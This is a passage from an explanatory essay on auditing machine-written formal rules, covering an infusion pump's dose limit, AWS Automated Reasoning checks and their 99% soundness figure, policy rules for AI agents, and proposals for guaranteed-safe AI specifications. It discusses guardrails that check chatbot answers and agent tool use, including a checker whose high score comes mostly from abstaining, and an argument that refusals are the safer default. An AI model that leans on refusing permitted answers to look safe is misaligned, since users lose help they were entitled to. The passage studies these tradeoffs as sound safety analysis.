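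Both directions assume that adding more entries to a total can't reduce it. This is false if the pump can also draw fluid back and the record shows this as a negative amount. Suppose the pump draws back 5 units at 0:00 and delivers 15 at 0:10. Version D accepts this because 15 − 5 = 10, but version B rejects it because the window starting at 0:10 contains only the 15. If the pump draws back another 5 units at 0:20, version B also accepts the delivery of 15, because every window now has a total of at most 10. The failed equivalence proof has exposed a fault in both formulas, which should count only deliveries.

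Whether back-translation exposes a fault depends on the wording. The fault in version A is visible in "In each clock hour, the pump delivers at most 10 units", but not if the word "clock" is left out.

| Flaw | Traces | Witness | Derived consequences | Second formalization | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock hours only (A) | If a record straddles the hour | No | If the auditor asks about deliveries close together | Unless it also uses clock hours | If the wording mentions clock hours |
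| Contradictory conditions (C) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unless it repeats both conditions | If the reader compares 30 with 45 |
| Withdrawals cancel deliveries (B, D) | If a record includes a withdrawal | No | If the auditor asks about a single large delivery | If it treats withdrawals differently | Unlikely |
| Nothing requires a delivery | If somebody marks an idle day as unacceptable | Only as a hint | If the auditor asks about ordered doses | No | No |

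None of the methods can settle three other questions:

- Is 10 the right limit? A pharmacist who already knew that 9 units was dangerous would mark such a record as unacceptable, but that would correct the requirement and not the translation.
- Is the sensor accurate? The formulas are about recorded amounts. If the sensor reads 20% low, the record shows 10 units when the patient has received 12.5.
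- What did nobody think of? The patient might be connected to two pumps that each deliver 10 units, or a power cut might erase the record so that the pump starts counting again from zero.

Answering these questions takes evidence from outside the specification, such as drug trials, measurements of the pump's output and reports of accidents with similar pumps.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

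Some companies already ask customers to audit machine-written rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, made its Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025. A customer uploads a policy document, such as an airline's refund rules, and AI models translate it into logical rules and variables. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, AI models translate the answer too, and a solver checks it against the rules.

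The customer's audit resembles the one for the pump. In an example from AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, the document grants parental leave to full-time employees with "12+ months" of service. The system generates a scenario that the rules allow, in which an employee with 3 months of service is eligible. The customer marks the scenario as wrong and explains why, and the system proposes changes to the rules.

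AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule as a model of good form: if an employee is full-time and has worked more than 12 months, then the employee is eligible. The rule doesn't make anyone else ineligible. If it were the only rule and a chatbot wrongly told a new employee that they qualified, the checker would return "satisfiable" rather than "invalid", because the claim is consistent with the rule but doesn't follow from it. The rule also leaves out an employee with exactly 12 months, whom "12+" presumably includes.

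Contradictory rules are easier to notice here than in the pump's version C. Such rules prove every claim, so a simple checker would approve everything. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a system that tests for contradictions before it tests whether a claim is valid. If a policy's rules conflict, the system answers "impossible" to every request it can clearly translate.

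The system also does a form of back-translation, using fixed templates rather than an AI model to put the rules into structured English. A "fidelity report" links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document.

Redundant translation protects only part of the process. Three AI models translate each chatbot answer, a solver compares the translations, and by default all three must agree. An and colleagues describe no such comparison for the policy itself, which a single process translates section by section, repairing malformed output. Human review is optional. A mistake in the translated policy affects every later answer that depends on the faulty rule.

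The checks cover only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The checker might approve this claim if no variable records whether a note is genuine, although it would probably list the phrase as untranslated. The checks only report their findings, so the customer's software has to decide whether to block an answer.

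### What 99% measures

AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), is marketing and doesn't define "verification accuracy". An and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS, report a similar figure, 99.4% soundness, on policies that nobody had reviewed. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals.

That figure comes from 1,689 decisions, of which 10 were wrong approvals. But the system approved only 169 of the 1,131 answers it should have approved, a recall of 14.9%. Of its 179 approvals, 5.6% were wrong. Its accuracy by the ordinary definition was 42.4%, because it failed to classify most of the correct answers as valid.

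A checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstaining and report recall alongside it. They argue that refusals do less harm than wrong approvals in regulated industries, because a chatbot can revise a refused answer or pass the customer to a person. That seems reasonable, but a customer who relies on an approval will care more about the 5.6% of the logical checker's approvals that were wrong. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, was wrong in 7.3% of its approvals and approved 55% of the correct answers. So the logical checker's approvals were only slightly more reliable, and most of its advantage in soundness came from approving fewer answers.

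An and colleagues compared an automatic translation of Ryanair's refund policy with a version that people had reviewed and revised. On 62 test answers, the revision raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 out of 18. Zero out of 18 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while revising, and about a third of the tests were new to them.

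The revision took several person-hours, partly because the document was unclear. One sentence offers a refund when a flight leaves at least five hours late but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim. Another excludes anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while a later section makes exceptions, such as for passengers the airline refused to board. The translation missed these exceptions. When a test question about a refused passenger returned "impossible", the reviewers found the two conflicting rules.

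AWS has since automated more of the audit. According to *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), the system can write test questions and answers from the customer's document. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a process that changes a policy until it passes the customer's tests. Using both could save a lot of work, but if nobody reads the generated tests, the tests and the rules may contain the same misreading. A pump policy could pass every test and still use clock hours if no test runs from one clock hour into the next.

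### Rules for AI agents

Agents need rules about actions as well as answers. AWS's AgentCore, a platform for running AI agents, checks each request to use a tool against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. Developers can describe a rule in English, and the system drafts the Cedar version. According to AWS, automated reasoning then looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Developers can also skip these checks and test only whether the rule fits the tools' data formats.

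A sample rule in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* lets an agent issue a refund if the amount is below 200. This limits each refund but not the total, so ten refunds of 199 would come to 1,990. The rule is correct if the company wanted a limit per refund, but a solver cannot determine whether it did.

AWS has since added Dogwood, an open-source language for rules about sequences of actions. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists rate limits, required orders of steps and cumulative effects among Dogwood's uses. The pump's limit is a rule of this kind, and whoever writes it still has to decide whether an hour means a clock hour or any 60 minutes.

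*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a different division of work, in which a generator turns an agent's instructions into Cedar rules. A deterministic critic checks the rules' syntax and looks for contradictions, and a second critic judges whether they reflect the spirit of the instructions. The deterministic critic could catch a contradiction like the one in version C, but only the second critic could detect that version A uses the wrong kind of hour.

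*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) reviews confidentiality agreements against a company's negotiating policy. It turns the policy into logical rules, and a language model answers small factual questions about each contract. Like the readings from the pump's flow sensor, these answers must be right for the rules to give the right result.

The AWS study *Safe Autoformalization* describes a method for choosing between competing formal versions of a rule. An AI model writes ten versions, and a solver orders them from strictest to most permissive. Starting from the strictest, the method asks an AI model whether the extra cases allowed by each weaker version would still meet the original requirement, and stops when the answer is no.

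One requirement was that every method in an AWS web interface (a method is a type of request it accepts) must have logging switched on. Seven of the ten formal versions allowed an interface with no methods, much as the pump's limit allows a pump that makes no deliveries, and four of those seven were equivalent to one another. The other three versions, also equivalent, required at least one method. The researchers wanted this stricter reading because AWS treats an interface without logging as a violation. A majority vote, which picks the largest group of equivalent versions, would have chosen the group of four. The solver also produced a formula describing exactly the cases on which the versions disagreed, interfaces with no methods, so a person could resolve the disagreement by answering one question.

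The ten versions disagreed for 20 of 64 requirements. An expert judged the method's choice safe in all 20 cases, while majority voting chose a version that allowed a violation in five of them. To establish the right answers, the researchers set up compliant and non-compliant systems on AWS and observed what happened. In a further 152 cases they found three unsafe choices, and they may have missed others because they inspected only the cases an AI judge had flagged. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the versions, answered the questions and acted as the judge, so it could have made the same misreading each time.

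### From one limit to a definition of harm

The pump's rule has one number and one unit of time, but An and colleagues' system turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. At five minutes per rule, reading them all once would take about 122 hours, or three working weeks, without checking how the rules interact. A solver can search the rules for contradictions, but a missing exception produces a contradiction only if another rule or a test question covers the same case.

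A broad notion such as harm also makes each method harder to apply. A nurse and a pharmacist would probably mark the record with deliveries at 0:59 and 1:01 the same way, but they might disagree about whether an ambulance that arrives after 12 minutes has harmed the patient, since the answer depends on the chosen default. Without agreed markings, a trace can't show that the formula is wrong. Two independent definitions of harm will almost certainly differ, so a proof of equivalence is unlikely, but the differences give people useful questions to settle.

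Back-translation may fail completely when a neural network supplies the meaning of a concept, which Dalrymple and colleagues allow in specifications. Such a rule might translate into English as "the network's estimate of harm stays below 0.1". A reader can't tell from this which outcomes the network scores as harmful, and would have to test the network on examples.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the auditing burden, such as using more than one specification. If a system has to satisfy several definitions of harm, a loophole in one does no damage as long as another closes it. Their guaranteed-safe bound would then apply to the combined condition. But the definitions could share an omission, and each additional one may rule out some useful actions.

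For self-driving cars they propose a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by which takes priority when two conflict. A rulebook for the pump might rank the hourly limit above the duty to deliver ordered doses. This avoids contradictions like the one caused by an order for 12 units, although the auditor then has to check the ranking as well as the rules. When a car leaves the conditions it was designed for, a backup system would follow a smaller set of core rules, which people could audit much more thoroughly than the full rulebook.

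Some of their other examples are still in ordinary language, such as the specification for a household robot, which includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". Before an auditor could apply the methods above, someone would have to replace that phrase with rules as concrete as the pump's, such as a limit on the force of the robot's arm. The auditor would then have to check whether the rules also cover hazards such as stairs, boiling water and the medicine cupboard.

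Another approach is to leave part of the goal unwritten. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI system share a goal that only the person knows, so the system has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections. Engineers could then try to prove that the system benefits the person. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a proof may need assumptions about how the person's behaviour reveals their preferences. For example, if a patient keeps pressing a button for more of the drug, the system has to judge whether the patient is in pain or has become dependent on it. An auditor would have to check the assumptions behind that judgement.
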